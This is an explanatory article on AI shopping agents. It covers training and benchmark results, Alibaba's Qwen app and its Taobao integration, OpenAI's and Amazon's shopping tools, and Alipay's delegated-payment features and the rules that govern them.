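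| Qwen3-8B, full success (%) | Whole request | Request and profile | Dialogue | Dialogue and profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.13 | 17.24 | 6.48 | 13.63 |
| After imitation | 32.47 | 30.98 | 29.27 | 30.49 |
| After both stages | 38.89 | 57.33 | 35.50 | 34.35 |

After both stages of training, the small model beat GPT-5 in every setting except the simplest. It learned the steps of a purchase through imitation, and reinforcement learning made it better at using profiles and matching details. It was still weak at matching options. When the whole request came in one message, it stayed within the price limit in 86% of runs but matched only 47% of the options.

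These gains may not carry over to the real Taobao, because the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each setting and tested it on the same catalogue it had practised on. Training like this can make a model very good at serving one simulated shopper in one small shop. Still, the results suggest that a cheap model with the right practice can do much of what a large general model does, which matters to a company that pays for every conversation.

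The choice of score also affected training. In the jacket example, finding the right colour or finding reflective strips would each raise the loose score from 0.71 to 0.86. The strict score would rise from 0.375 to 0.50 for the strips but to 0.75 for the colour, because only half of the options matched to begin with. The strict score therefore gives the model more reward for improving its weakest area. Without the imitation stage, training with the strict score led to more successful purchases than the loose score in three of the four settings and about the same number in the fourth.

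### When the wrong product is good enough

The badminton dialogue shows a problem with having only one correct answer. After two unsuitable suggestions, the agent offers the Yonex SHB520WCR, a wide, unisex shoe in white and blue, size 40, for 400 yuan. The simulated shopper agrees that the colour, fit and price are right, but rejects the shoe because it isn't the SHB510WCR, which costs 528 yuan.

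The annotator's request didn't mention a model number. Going by the agent's description, the SHB520WCR seems to meet every requirement except proof that the shoes are genuine, which the agent hadn't checked yet. Many people would have bought it and saved 128 yuan. The example also suggests that the annotators missed some rival products in their search.

Real shoppers don't converge on one product either. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people do two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They then gave an AI agent each person's background and had it repeat the tasks as that person's "digital twin". The twins mostly agreed with their humans about whether to buy, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. This is a reason not to read every mismatch as bad advice, and to be careful about using simulated shoppers in place of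 real ones.

Researchers can check such simulations against recorded behaviour. For *UserArena*, a project with several Alibaba researchers, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform. They use these sessions to test whether simulated users click, browse and buy as the real ones did, and whether a simulation predicts the result of a real A/B test. ShopSimulator's shopper has not been checked in this way.

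Two tests from the summer of 2026 help to estimate how much the one-answer rule matters, because they count exact matches but also accept other products that meet every requirement. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave seven models 662 tasks with Amazon products. Of 1,838 correct answers, 95.5% were the exact target, so accepting alternatives made little difference. Accepting alternatives mattered more in *MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8's first suggestion was on the annotators' list of products in 55.0% of cases and met all the requirements in 64.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 61.4% and 64.7%.

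If the effect in ShopSimulator is of similar size, GPT-5's true success rate was above 33% but probably still below 50%. Even the looser rule requires a product to meet every condition. A shopper who asked for blue may be happy with grey at half the price, but an agent that chose it would get no credit in either test.

In other cases, only the exact product is correct. In 35.8% of the conversations Hao and colleagues used, the shopper had sent a picture and wanted that exact item. They chose the conversations to balance different kinds of request, so the share among all shoppers may be quite different.

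### What newer models can do

A higher score in a later test doesn't by itself mean that agents have improved, because scores depend heavily on the task. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.65% of tasks in ShopSimulator, 39.6% in EComAgentBench and 71% in a test by the Chinese retailer JD.com. Its successor GPT-5.2 scored only 17.76% in *ShoppingComp* (2025), where models have to find products on the open web that meet many conditions.

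Comparing models within one test is safer. In EComAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 39.6%, GPT-5.4 47.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 57.1%. Like ShopSimulator, the test puts some of the shopper's requirements in the request and some in a profile, and the agent learns others only by asking. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request, but still only about 70% of those in the profile or those it had to ask about. Du and colleagues point out that nearly all the models read the profile but then failed to use what they had read.

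MMShopBench is the closest to the assistant that Alibaba launched in May 2026. The researchers work at Alibaba and took the conversations from an unnamed shopping assistant that was in public use in June and July. The dates fit the Qwen Shopping Assistant, but Taobao also had other AI shopping tools.

The test used 289 conversations, selected from 10,000 that included a picture, in which the shopper wanted a product and a suitable one existed. The agents searched a fixed catalogue of 100,000 products by text and image. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, ranking a suitable product first in 64.7% of cases and in the top three in 73.4%. Real use would include vaguer requests and some that no product can satisfy.

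The open Qwen models did badly without special training. Qwen3.5-122B put a suitable product first in 5.5% of cases, but in 52.9% after training on Gemini's runs on other real conversations. A much smaller Qwen model also reached 52.9%. Like the ShopSimulator results, this suggests that practice at the task matters more than size. The results don't show how well the live assistant works, because Alibaba may use a different model with different training.

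Agents sometimes found the right product but didn't recommend it. In one case, a shopper sent a photograph of a kettle to ask about the wooden tray behind it. The search found a suitable tray, but the agent left it out of its answer. When Hao and colleagues made the agent check every product it had found against the full request before answering, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate for the first three products rose from 65.4% to 72.0%. The Relevance Verifier in LEAPS does much the same job for search results.

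In longer conversations, agents again have to handle follow-ups like "the second one, but cheaper". *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the JD.com test in which GPT-5 reached 71%, used a language model to play shoppers who changed their budget, rejected suggestions or added a second purchase halfway through. A session counted as a success if it ended in a workable decision to buy, an easier goal than finding one particular product. Agents were better at writing a good reply than at keeping track of what the shopper currently wanted. For keeping track, they averaged 0.23 out of 2 in sessions that the shopper abandoned and 0.98 in the others. The success rate rose to 82% after the team added software that stores the shopper's current wishes and blocks suggestions based on outdated ones.

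Buying several things at once is even harder, especially with discounts. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from another JD.com team, asked agents to put together baskets, such as the parts for a gaming computer, while staying within a budget and using the best combination of five or six coupons. Any basket that worked was acceptable. GPT-5.5 passed each of the four groups of checks in 84% to 92% of tasks, but all four in only 61.2%, because a single mistake makes the whole order fail.

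That result was for GPT-5.5 with "thinking" switched on, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. Without it, the success rate fell to 14.4%, and the share of tasks with the best coupons fell from 94.2% to 39.2%. A company that runs a shopping app has an incentive to limit this reasoning, since it costs money and keeps the shopper waiting.

*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests the most recent models, but only on giving advice. The models receive the conversation and a set of product records, and they don't search or buy. GPT-6.1 Sol met 95.9% of the basic criteria, such as following the shopper's conditions and sticking to the facts in the records, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max met 95.4%. For models of late 2026, giving acceptable advice about products whose records they are given is close to a solved problem. These models would probably also beat the summer's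 results on search and purchase, where the strongest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models did much worse on Dai and colleagues' criteria for excellent advice than on the basic ones. These criteria tested whether a reply really helped someone decide, for example by comparing the options or explaining what to buy first. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting 39.8% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol met 29.6%. On the basic criteria, the most common failure was making a claim about a product that its record didn't support. The next most common was promising that something would suit the shopper when the record gave no good reason to think so.

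## January to April 2026: first purchases by chat, in China and the United States

In January 2026, Alibaba began letting people buy things through its chatbot app, Qwen. It announced on 15 January that it had linked the app to Taobao, Alipay, the travel service Fliggy, the map service Amap, and Taobao Instant Commerce, its fast delivery service for meals, drinks and other goods (Alibaba, 2026). Anyone in China could try the new functions.

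At the launch, Wu Jia, an Alibaba vice president, asked the app for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. The app placed the order, applied the discounts and paid inside the chat, and the tea arrived soon afterwards.

For ordinary goods, the app covered only "a handful" of product categories, according to Global Times. It used Taobao's product data and customer reviews to recommend products, but shoppers still had to go to Taobao to buy them. Payment in the chat worked only for Instant Commerce orders, after the user had confirmed them. So the trial left out the hardest part of what ShopSimulator tested, which was choosing the right version of the right product and buying it. Someone who orders bubble tea usually knows what they want, and a wrong order does little harm.

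### A giveaway of 3 billion yuan

On 6 February, shortly before the Lunar New Year, Alibaba began a 3 billion yuan (about US$437 million) promotion to encourage people to buy through the Qwen app. Users got 25 yuan coupons for takeaway food, fast delivery, cinema tickets, flights and hotels. The coupons had no minimum spend, so a drink that cost less than 25 yuan was free. Michigan Public (2026) described videos and reports of chaos at some takeaway shops as the orders came in.

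Alibaba's rivals were spending heavily too. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan to promote its chatbot Yuanbao, and ByteDance advertised its chatbot Doubao during the New Year's Eve television gala. On 14 February China's market regulator summoned seven large platform companies and warned them against "excessive competition", as reported in Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026).

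Users placed nearly 200 million orders through the Qwen app over the Spring Festival holiday. eHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) lists 55 million cups of milk tea, 35 million of fruit tea and 11 million of coffee. If most drink orders were for a single cup, these drinks made up about half of all orders.

Estimates of the app's daily users differ widely. The research firm QuestMobile counted 73.5 million on 7 February, the second day of the promotion. Pan and Goh reported for Reuters that another firm, AICPB, put the peak at 30 million, on New Year's Eve, 16 February. Alibaba published no daily figure of its own. AICPB estimated that the app had under 10 million daily users in early February, while Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) includes a Morgan Stanley analysis with a starting figure of about 17 million. The firms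 may define a user differently, but on either set of figures, daily use at least tripled.

It's harder to tell how many of these people stayed. AICPB still counted 22 million daily users on 21 February. The app had lost fewer users than the other two big chatbots, which AICPB credited to its practical everyday uses. But Alibaba had extended the coupons several times, eventually until 3 March, so users that day could still get a discount. Morgan Stanley's analysts therefore thought it was too early to judge.

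They also noted that the average time each user spent in the app fell from 6.3 minutes a day to 3, which they took as a sign that people came for the coupons. That may be right, but the average can fall without any of the earlier users losing interest. Newcomers may have spent little time in the app because ordering a cup of tea shouldn't take long. If 17 million people had kept spending 6.3 minutes a day, and 56.5 million newcomers had spent 2 minutes each, the average would have been 3 minutes.

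### What a free first order shows

In March, Alibaba reported in its *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) that about 140 million people had their first AI-driven shopping experience in the Qwen app by the end of February. News reports often repeat the number without mentioning that "shopping" includes food, groceries, tickets and travel. The figure doesn't measure how many people chose a Taobao product with the app's help.

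The figures are also not evidence that many of these people had formed a habit. Two hundred million orders from 140 million people is about 1.4 orders each. If everyone counted ordered at least once, at most 60 million orders were repeats, so at least 80 million people ordered only once. The real number of one-time buyers was probably a little lower, because the order count stops around 23 February and the count of people runs to the end of the month.

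The orders are good evidence that the system worked. It took requests from tens of millions of people who had never used it, matched them with shops and collected payment, while the shops were struggling to keep up. Nearly half of the orders came from county-level towns, according to Caixin Global, so the promotion also reached beyond the big cities where people usually take up new technology first. People who have confirmed one payment in a chat may also be less wary of the next.

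The orders are weak evidence that people like to buy by chat, because many customers would have used almost any app that gave them free tea. Alibaba could have tested this by giving one random group of users a coupon for the Qwen app and another the same coupon for its ordinary delivery app, then counting how many full-price orders each group placed after the coupons expired. The published figures include no such comparison. They are also weak evidence of the quality of the app's advice, since few people need advice to order milk tea.

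Morgan Stanley estimated the subsidy at 5 billion yuan, well above the announced budget, by assuming that every order used a full 25-yuan coupon. Depending on which total is right, Alibaba paid between 21 and 36 yuan for each of its 140 million first-time users. Whether that was a good price depends on whether those users return for larger purchases, such as air conditioners, or only wanted the tea. Alibaba had a free cash outflow of RMB 17.3 billion in the March quarter, compared with an inflow of RMB 3.7 billion a year earlier. Alibaba (2026) named "user acquisition of Qwen app" among the main reasons, along with spending on fast delivery.

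### OpenAI's attempt to sell other companies' goods

OpenAI, which owned no shop, had started selling goods in ChatGPT a few months before Alibaba's trial. Its feature, Instant Checkout, opened in September 2025 and let users in the United States buy from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods. OpenAI promised to add more than a million shops that use Shopify's software.

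OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explains how a purchase worked. A user asked for, for example, running shoes under $100, and ChatGPT showed products from across the web. If the seller took part in the scheme, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the address and payment. ChatGPT then sent the order to the seller's computers using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a format OpenAI had developed with the payment company Stripe. The seller accepted or declined the order, charged the customer, sent the goods and handled any returns. For security, ChatGPT passed on a payment token that worked only for that seller and that amount.

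Sellers paid OpenAI a small fee for each completed purchase. OpenAI said that nobody could pay for a better place in the results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. The same announcement included an exception for products sold by several merchants, where ChatGPT took into account whether each merchant offered Instant Checkout.

The design's weakness was that OpenAI needed an agreement and a technical connection with every shop. In November 2025 it launched a separate shopping tool that searched the whole web, but did not include Instant Checkout because so few shops had joined. A spokesperson told Jones (2025, *OpenAI launches shopping assistant*) that without a connection, the model would have to guess how to complete each shop's checkout. Finding products was also still difficult. By OpenAI's own figures, the new tool found items that met every part of a request 64%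 of the time, up from 37% for ChatGPT before.

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it did so because the first version hadn't been flexible enough for merchants. ChatGPT would focus on helping people find products, and shops would use their own checkouts.

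The people involved gave more specific reasons. The news site The Information reported that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were live. Shopify told Forrester the number was closer to 30, according to the research firm's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform* reported that OpenAI had to connect some merchants by hand. Forrester's analysts also blamed poor stock data. ChatGPT mostly relied on shops' website listings, so it could offer items that had sold out or that sellers had never meant to sell through a chatbot.

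With so few shops, low sales wouldn't prove much about what shoppers want. But Etsy offered millions of items through ChatGPT and didn't sell many of them there, a spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). Walmart, the largest American retailer to take part, found that its conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for products that shoppers clicked through to buy on Walmart's site.

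The Walmart figure compares different sets of products, and the checkout could handle only one item at a time. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, said customers were afraid of getting five boxes instead of one, and didn't want to buy one thing separately when they already had others in their Walmart cart. These objections apply to this particular checkout, and a chat with a basket for several items might have done better. They also help explain why bubble tea suited the Qwen app so well, since a drink comes from one shop in one delivery.

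Retailers had their own reasons to hold back. One executive told Modern Retail that the feature wouldn't be ready until it had live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and customer data. A better language model wouldn't resolve the objection raised by Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana. He asked why a retailer would let another company control its customers, since it could then no longer show them its other products.

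OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, at first for a limited number of American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. A user saves a payment card once and asks one of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, to buy something. The user then checks the shop, the items and the total, and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) points out that this still depends on retailers, whose websites may block the agent or mistake it for an attack. OpenAI plans to let agents buy without asking each time, within limits the user sets. Many people may not want that yet. In a survey by the security company Okta, only 31% said they would let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't checked.

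In early November, Google also began to let shoppers in Canada buy through its Gemini app and AI search, with payment by Google Pay and the shop remaining the seller, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026).

### Amazon's Rufus and the shop's own assistant

Amazon avoided most of these problems by launching its assistant, Rufus, inside its own shopping app in 2024. Shoppers can ask Rufus questions, compare prices and check reviews, then buy through Amazon as usual. Amazon already has the stock and price data and the customer's card and address, so it doesn't have to persuade another retailer to share anything. It can also put everything in one basket.

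KrASIA cites people in the industry who found Rufus unreliable, and weaker on questions that Amazon's own data couldn't answer. They partly blamed Amazon's language model, which may not have been as good as the best ones. The article, written for 36Kr, clearly favours Alibaba's approach. It repeats Amazon's claim that Rufus users are more likely to buy, then says that relatively few Rufus conversations lead to a purchase, without explaining how both can be true.

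By November 2026 Amazon had blocked at least one outside agent from its shop: Muse, made by Meta, the owner of Facebook. It was less hostile to OpenAI, in which it had agreed in February to invest $50 billion as part of a partnership. Forrester's analysts thought that the most popular chatbot and the most popular shopping site might together dominate this kind of commerce.

Walmart has been more open to other companies' AI. In March it put its own shopping environment inside ChatGPT, where customers can use their Walmart account, loyalty benefits and payment methods. In October it announced rules for other companies' agents. Each agent would get its own profile in the customer's account, and the customer would approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. The agents wouldn't see card details. This lets Walmart reach chatbot users while keeping control of the checkout.

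### Alibaba's case for owning everything

The Qwen app combines a general chatbot like ChatGPT with a shop like Amazon's, and Alibaba controls both. The table shows how the three services worked in early 2026, before Alibaba opened its whole catalogue to the app in May.

| | ChatGPT with Instant Checkout | Rufus | Qwen app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it could sell | goods from outside shops that had joined | goods on Amazon | food and drinks; it also recommended some Taobao goods |
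| Where the purchase ended | in the chat | in Amazon's shop | in the chat for food and drinks, in Taobao for other goods |
| Who had to agree | OpenAI and each shop | Amazon | Alibaba |

For Taobao goods, the Qwen app in January worked much like ChatGPT after OpenAI's retreat in March. The chatbot helped people choose, and the shop handled the sale. But Alibaba could change this on its own, because it already ran the search engine, order system and returns process for billions of listings. Connecting the chatbot to Taobao once would reach all of its sellers, whereas OpenAI had connected about 30 Shopify merchants in five months.

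Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called tight integration between the model and the application "the critical priority", Modern Retail reported in March. A team that controls both can add a function the model lacks, such as a stock check, and can train the model on how people really shop. Small Qwen models improved with practice in ShopSimulator, which suggests that such training could matter a great deal. KrASIA similarly argues that chatbot companies lack shops and delivery, while shopping companies may lack good models. Amazon also has its own models and runs its own checkout. Alibaba differs in having a chatbot that people open for other reasons, such as planning a trip, and that can then sell them something.

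### The case against

A shopper who uses such an assistant sees only one company's catalogue. Suppose an air conditioner costs 2,000 yuan from the cheapest seller on Taobao and 1,850 yuan on JD.com. An assistant that searches only Taobao can compare every Taobao seller correctly and still recommend paying 150 yuan too much. With so many sellers competing on Taobao, the difference will often be small, but the shopper cannot tell from the chat. ChatGPT, which searched the web, could in principle have found the cheaper offer.

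Alibaba also earns money from sellers' advertising. In the December 2025 quarter, customer management revenue, which includes this advertising, was RMB 102.7 billion, or 36% of the group's total. It grew only 1% from a year earlier, which Alibaba attributed mainly to weaker trade and the fading effect of its software service fee. Such slow growth makes it more tempting for Alibaba to sell places in the assistant's answers, or to recommend products on which the company earns more.

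Other companies have had the same conflict. Amazon also sells advertising in its search results, and OpenAI took a fee on sales and gave some weight to sellers who paid it. But shoppers in ChatGPT could check a recommendation against the shop's own site, and a shop that thought it was treated unfairly could still reach customers in other ways. On Taobao, Alibaba decides how a seller appears in both search and the chat.

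The Chinese authorities fined Alibaba in 2021 for breaking antitrust law. The Next Web's *Alibaba integrates Qwen AI with Taobao for end-to-end agentic shopping* (2026) raises the risk that they could regulate AI shopping differently from ordinary online shops. For now, competition is the main check on the company. Alibaba has been losing market share to PDD, which owns the discount marketplace Pinduoduo, and to the shopping service of the video app Douyin. JD.com and the delivery company Meituan have launched their own AI shopping apps, and ByteDance is connecting Doubao to Douyin's shop. Shoppers can ask several apps whether 2,000 yuan is a good price, but they have to compare the answers themselves.

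## May 2026: what Alibaba launched and how a purchase runs

On 11 May 2026 Alibaba launched two ways to shop on Taobao by chat. Users could now buy goods from the whole catalogue in the Qwen app, and the Taobao app gained the Qwen Shopping Assistant. The two had different functions at launch.

| | Qwen app | Qwen Shopping Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where shoppers open it | in its own app, from version 6.9.1 | in the messages tab of the Taobao app |
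| What it could do at launch | find, compare and order goods; search from a photo or a vague description; suggest sets of products; handle deliveries and after-sales requests | answer product questions; compare products side by side; show clothes on the shopper's photo; combine coupons; order at a target price |
| What Alibaba only promised | virtual try-on; reminders when a regular purchase is running low | virtual try-on for shoes and accessories |

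Most of this comes from Alibaba's launch announcement. The version number and the photo search come from a Qwen team statement reported in CnTechPost's *Alibaba integrates AI model Qwen with Taobao to create conversational shopping experience*. On launch day, Alibaba placed virtual try-on and price tracking inside Taobao, as a Reuters report by Yu and Hall had already done. The Next Web drew on that report but, a day before the launch, placed both features in the Qwen app.

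The Securities Times, quoted by Global Times, called the launch the world's first deep integration of a giant shopping platform with a leading AI app. *Qwen-Taobao integration to boost 618 shopping* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance began testing a close rival in March, with purchases and payments inside its Doubao chatbot.

### From an open question to three blazers

In one of Alibaba's examples, a person who has just received their first pay cheque asks the Qwen app what to buy as a gift. The app asks about budget and style, then suggests products. To continue the example with invented details, suppose the shopper decides on a navy blazer for the office, in size M, for up to 700 yuan.

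The assistant also looks at past orders. If the shopper's last three jackets were size M, it may assume M again without asking. That assumption can be wrong if two of those jackets were presents for a sister, and the shopper may not notice until the parcel arrives because the assistant never mentioned size.

According to the company statement quoted by Global Times, the assistant can also correct unsuitable requirements. If a shopper asks for a heavy wool blazer for July, it might suggest linen. A good shop assistant would do the same, but shoppers would find it hard to tell a mistaken correction from good advice. The Qwen team says the app also tells people what they don't need to buy. That would be valuable, and a little surprising, because Alibaba earns money on sales.

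Next, the agent searches the catalogue, perhaps using LEAPS. The most likely error at this step is missing a good product. The chat shows three blazers, and the shopper can't tell from it that the catalogue also had a better one at 550 yuan. A shopper can check by typing "navy blazer" into Taobao's ordinary search box, but that means doing the scrolling that the chat was supposed to replace.

The assistant compares the three blazers using customer reviews, which often mention things that sellers leave out, such as a blazer running small. But a model can't read every review for every question. If each blazer has 5,000 reviews of 40 tokens, the reviews for all three total 600,000 tokens. Software must therefore select the relevant reviews or summarise them in advance. A summary such as "most buyers are happy with the quality" can be accurate and still omit the 50 buyers whose lining tore in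 the first week.

A harder example from Alibaba's announcement is an electric toothbrush that is safe for sensitive gums. A listing may specify soft bristles or a pressure sensor, and reviewers may write that the brush feels gentle, but neither establishes that it is safe for a particular person's gums. If the assistant calls the brush safe anyway, shoppers can catch the mistake by opening the listing, and they probably should check the listing for anything related to health.

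### Trying the blazer on

The shopper can now upload a photo of themselves to see how the blazer would look on them. Alibaba says a multimodal model simulates the garment on the person, including the fabric's texture and how it hangs. Users can combine several garments into an outfit and get styling suggestions based on current trends.

The launch announcement doesn't explain the method. Systems of this kind commonly first find the person's outline and pose in the photo and blank out the clothes. An image model then uses the blanked photo and the shop's picture of the blazer to fill in the gap. Many of these models use diffusion, which means they start from random noise and remove a little at a time, guided at each step by the two pictures, until an image of the person in the blazer emerges.

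To train the model, developers need pairs of pictures showing the same garment alone and on a person. They blank out the garment in the second picture, have the model restore it, and adjust the model based on how much its version differs from the original. With enough pairs, the model learns how wool creases at the elbow and how a striped pattern bends around a shoulder. Clothing sellers routinely post both kinds of picture, so a marketplace like Taobao has plenty of pairs to train on.

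A model trained this way learns what clothes look like, not whether they fit. A phone photo and a product picture don't show the shopper's chest measurement or how much the cloth stretches. People in sellers' pictures mostly wear clothes that fit them, so the model will tend to draw a blazer that fits, and sizes M and L may produce nearly the same image. Developers can add measurements to such a system, but Alibaba's announcement mentions only the photo.

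Virtual try-on is therefore likely to be more useful for judging colour and style than size. If it works well, shoppers should less often return clothes because they dislike the look. The Next Web listed return rates among the figures that would show whether the launch had succeeded, and noted that Alibaba had not committed to publishing them.

### Coupons, payment and delivery

During festivals such as 618, the assistant gathers the available discounts and recommends the cheapest combination at checkout. Finding that combination can be difficult. Suppose the blazer costs 680 yuan and the shopper can use one of two coupons, either 60 yuan off or 12% off. Taobao then takes another 50 yuan off for every full 300 yuan that remains. These rules are invented, but festival discounts often work this way.

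| | 60 yuan off | 12% off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price after the coupon | 620.00 | 598.40 |
| Further discount | 100.00 | 50.00 |
| Final price | 520.00 | 548.40 |

The 12% coupon saves more at first, but it brings the price just under 600 yuan, which halves the second discount. Software that tries every combination will find the cheapest one immediately. If a language model picks the biggest coupon instead, the shopper will pay 28.40 yuan more. The shopper would see a valid discount and a price well below 680 yuan, and have no reason to suspect a mistake. Alibaba's announcement doesn't explain how the assistant calculates discounts.

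To place the order, the agent must pass the seller's exact version of the product to Taobao's order system, along with the quantity and address. Choosing the right colour and size was a persistent weakness of the agents in ShopSimulator. The shopper can catch errors in these order details by reading the order summary before paying.

Payment goes through Alipay AI Pay, a service for purchases through AI agents. Its rules follow a protocol that Alipay published in January with partners including the Qwen app. According to *支付宝推中国首个AI Agent商业协定 可用对话购物 「付费仍由用户主导」* (2026), the protocol allows two kinds of payment. With immediate payment, the shopper picks a product from the agent's suggestions, confirms the purchase and verifies their identity. With delegated authorisation, the shopper sets conditions in advance and the agent can order later, even when the shopper is offline. An ordinary purchase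 of the blazer uses immediate payment, which matches The Next Web's statement that the user gives the final confirmation.

After that, the shopper can ask in the chat where the parcel is, or say that the blazer is too tight and should go back. Alibaba says the agent's skills cover order management, logistics, and after-sales service, but its announcement doesn't list the individual skills or specify which ones require confirmation.

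That matters more for some skills than for others. If the agent gives the wrong delivery date, the shopper can check Taobao's order page and no harm is done. If it cancels the wrong order, or files a return for the blazer when the shopper meant the shirt, the mistake affects an actual order. The reason the agent enters for a return can also matter, because the seller may owe the return postage for a faulty blazer but not for one that is too small. The seller's reply may come from another AI, since Alibaba is upgrading its merchant chatbot, Dianxiaomi, to handle more complex conversations.

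### Orders at a target price

To use the Taobao assistant's price tracker, a shopper chooses an item from a particular seller and sets a target price. Alibaba says the assistant orders the item automatically if the price falls to that level within 30 days. According to reports on the Alipay side of the feature, the shopper consents days or weeks before the purchase, which resolves most of the apparent contradiction with The Next Web's account of a final confirmation.

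Alipay calls the feature "AI low price buy". According to *Alipay has launched the "AI Low Price Help Snatch" function*, the shopper asks the assistant for a product at a low price, selects one of the suggestions, then authorises the task in Alipay with a face scan or password. At launch the feature worked only for goods under 1,000 yuan. The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao* adds that each authorisation covers a single purchase. Fintech News Hong Kong's *Alipay AI Pay Turns AI Into Personal Shopper That Automates Buying* (2026) also describes the payment as automatic once the price reaches the target.

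For the blazer, with invented prices, the tracker might work like this:

| Date | Price in yuan | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 May | 680 | The shopper chooses navy, size M, sets a target of 600 and scans their face |
| 1 June | 640 | Nothing |
| 16 June | 595 | The assistant orders the blazer, Alipay pays 595 yuan, and the authorisation ends |
| 18 June | 560 | Nothing, because the shopper already has the blazer |

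The shopper saves 85 yuan without having to watch the price, and the assistant can't buy a second blazer two days later. But the assistant doesn't wait for the lowest price. A target of 570 yuan would have saved another 35 yuan in this case, but the assistant would have bought nothing if the price had stopped at 580.

The tracker also follows only one seller's item, so if another shop offers the same blazer for 530 yuan on 10 June, the assistant may still wait for the first seller to reach 600. The published descriptions don't explain whether the target refers to the displayed price or the price after coupons. In the coupon example, the blazer was listed at 680 yuan but cost 520, so the assistant would buy it if the tracker applied every coupon but not if it used only the displayed price. This could determine whether the feature is useful during 618, when sellers give much of their discount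 as coupons.

The bigger risk is that the shopper's wishes change. The Paypers compares the arrangement to automatic payment of utility bills, but people have to pay those bills anyway, whereas buying a blazer is optional. Someone who buys a better blazer in a shop on 10 June and forgets about the tracker will have two by the end of the month.

So it matters how easily people can cancel, but the launch reports on the tracker don't explain how. BNE Intellinews' *China's Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents* reported that users of a related Alipay service, which lets other companies' agents pay, could change or cancel an order at any point with one command. On 26 May Alipay introduced AI Wallet, a page in its app where people can manage agents' tasks before and during payment and review spending afterwards. A shopper would probably cancel the blazer there, although Alipay's announcement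 doesn't mention the Taobao tracker.

The 1,000-yuan limit applies to each purchase, and the launch reports don't mention any limit on the number of tasks. Ten forgotten trackers could together spend nearly 10,000 yuan. Alipay's competitor WeChat Pay chose a different safeguard in June. Its "AI card" holds a separate pot of money for agents to spend, which caps the total loss and would work well alongside a per-purchase limit.

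By September, Alipay had announced more kinds of automatic purchase. 李 (2026), in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*, describes one that reorders goods at fixed intervals and another that buys a product as soon as a seller lists or restocks it. Before an agent makes a payment, a security system checks who the agent is, what the purchase is for and whether the user has authorised it. The system allows the payment if everything matches, asks the user if the result is unclear, and blocks the payment if the agent has clearly exceeded its authority. It also keeps a record for use in disputes.

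These checks should stop the assistant from paying 695 yuan when the shopper authorised 600. They can't easily detect that the shopper no longer wants the blazer. They will also miss an earlier misunderstanding, such as the wrong size, if the authorisation includes it.

Alipay also plans an AI wallet agent that keeps the user's original request and compares it with the result before releasing the money. In 李's example, Qwen decides which coffee to order, and the wallet agent checks that it is the coffee the user asked for. This is the same idea as the Relevance Verifier in LEAPS, applied to payments. It will help most if the wallet agent reads the request independently, because if it starts from Qwen's summary, it will inherit Qwen's mistakes.

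### Who pays for a mistake

If the blazer arrives in the wrong size, it may be unclear who is at fault. The shopper may have tapped the wrong option, the seller may have packed the wrong parcel, or the assistant may have ordered M when the shopper wrote L. Ordinary online shopping rules cover the first two cases, but the third is new.

China's payment industry adopted its first guidelines on AI payments on 24 August 2026. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes them as a convention that the state-backed Payment and Clearing Association issued under the central bank's guidance. The convention is self-regulation for the association's members, not a law. 杜 (2026), in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*, sets out three stages of development, in which an agent first assists with a payment, then pays by itself under conditions the user has set, and finally pays by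 itself under broad conditions.

An ordinary purchase through the Qwen app belongs to the first stage. The price tracker, which Alibaba had by then been offering for more than three months, fits the second almost exactly. Under the convention, members must report second- and third-stage services to the association before offering them to the public. They must also test these services, provide human support and have a fallback if something goes wrong. For agent payments in general, members must sign an agreement with the user that sets out the limits of the authorisation and who is responsible for what, and must use safeguards such as spending limits.

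Under the convention's liability principle, whoever provides the payment service is responsible for the safety of the user's account and money. Alipay would therefore be responsible for a payment that a thief made, or for one of 695 yuan under an authorisation for 600. The principle doesn't obviously cover the wrong size, because Alipay paid the right amount to the right seller under a valid authorisation, and the mistake happened earlier, in Alibaba's assistant.

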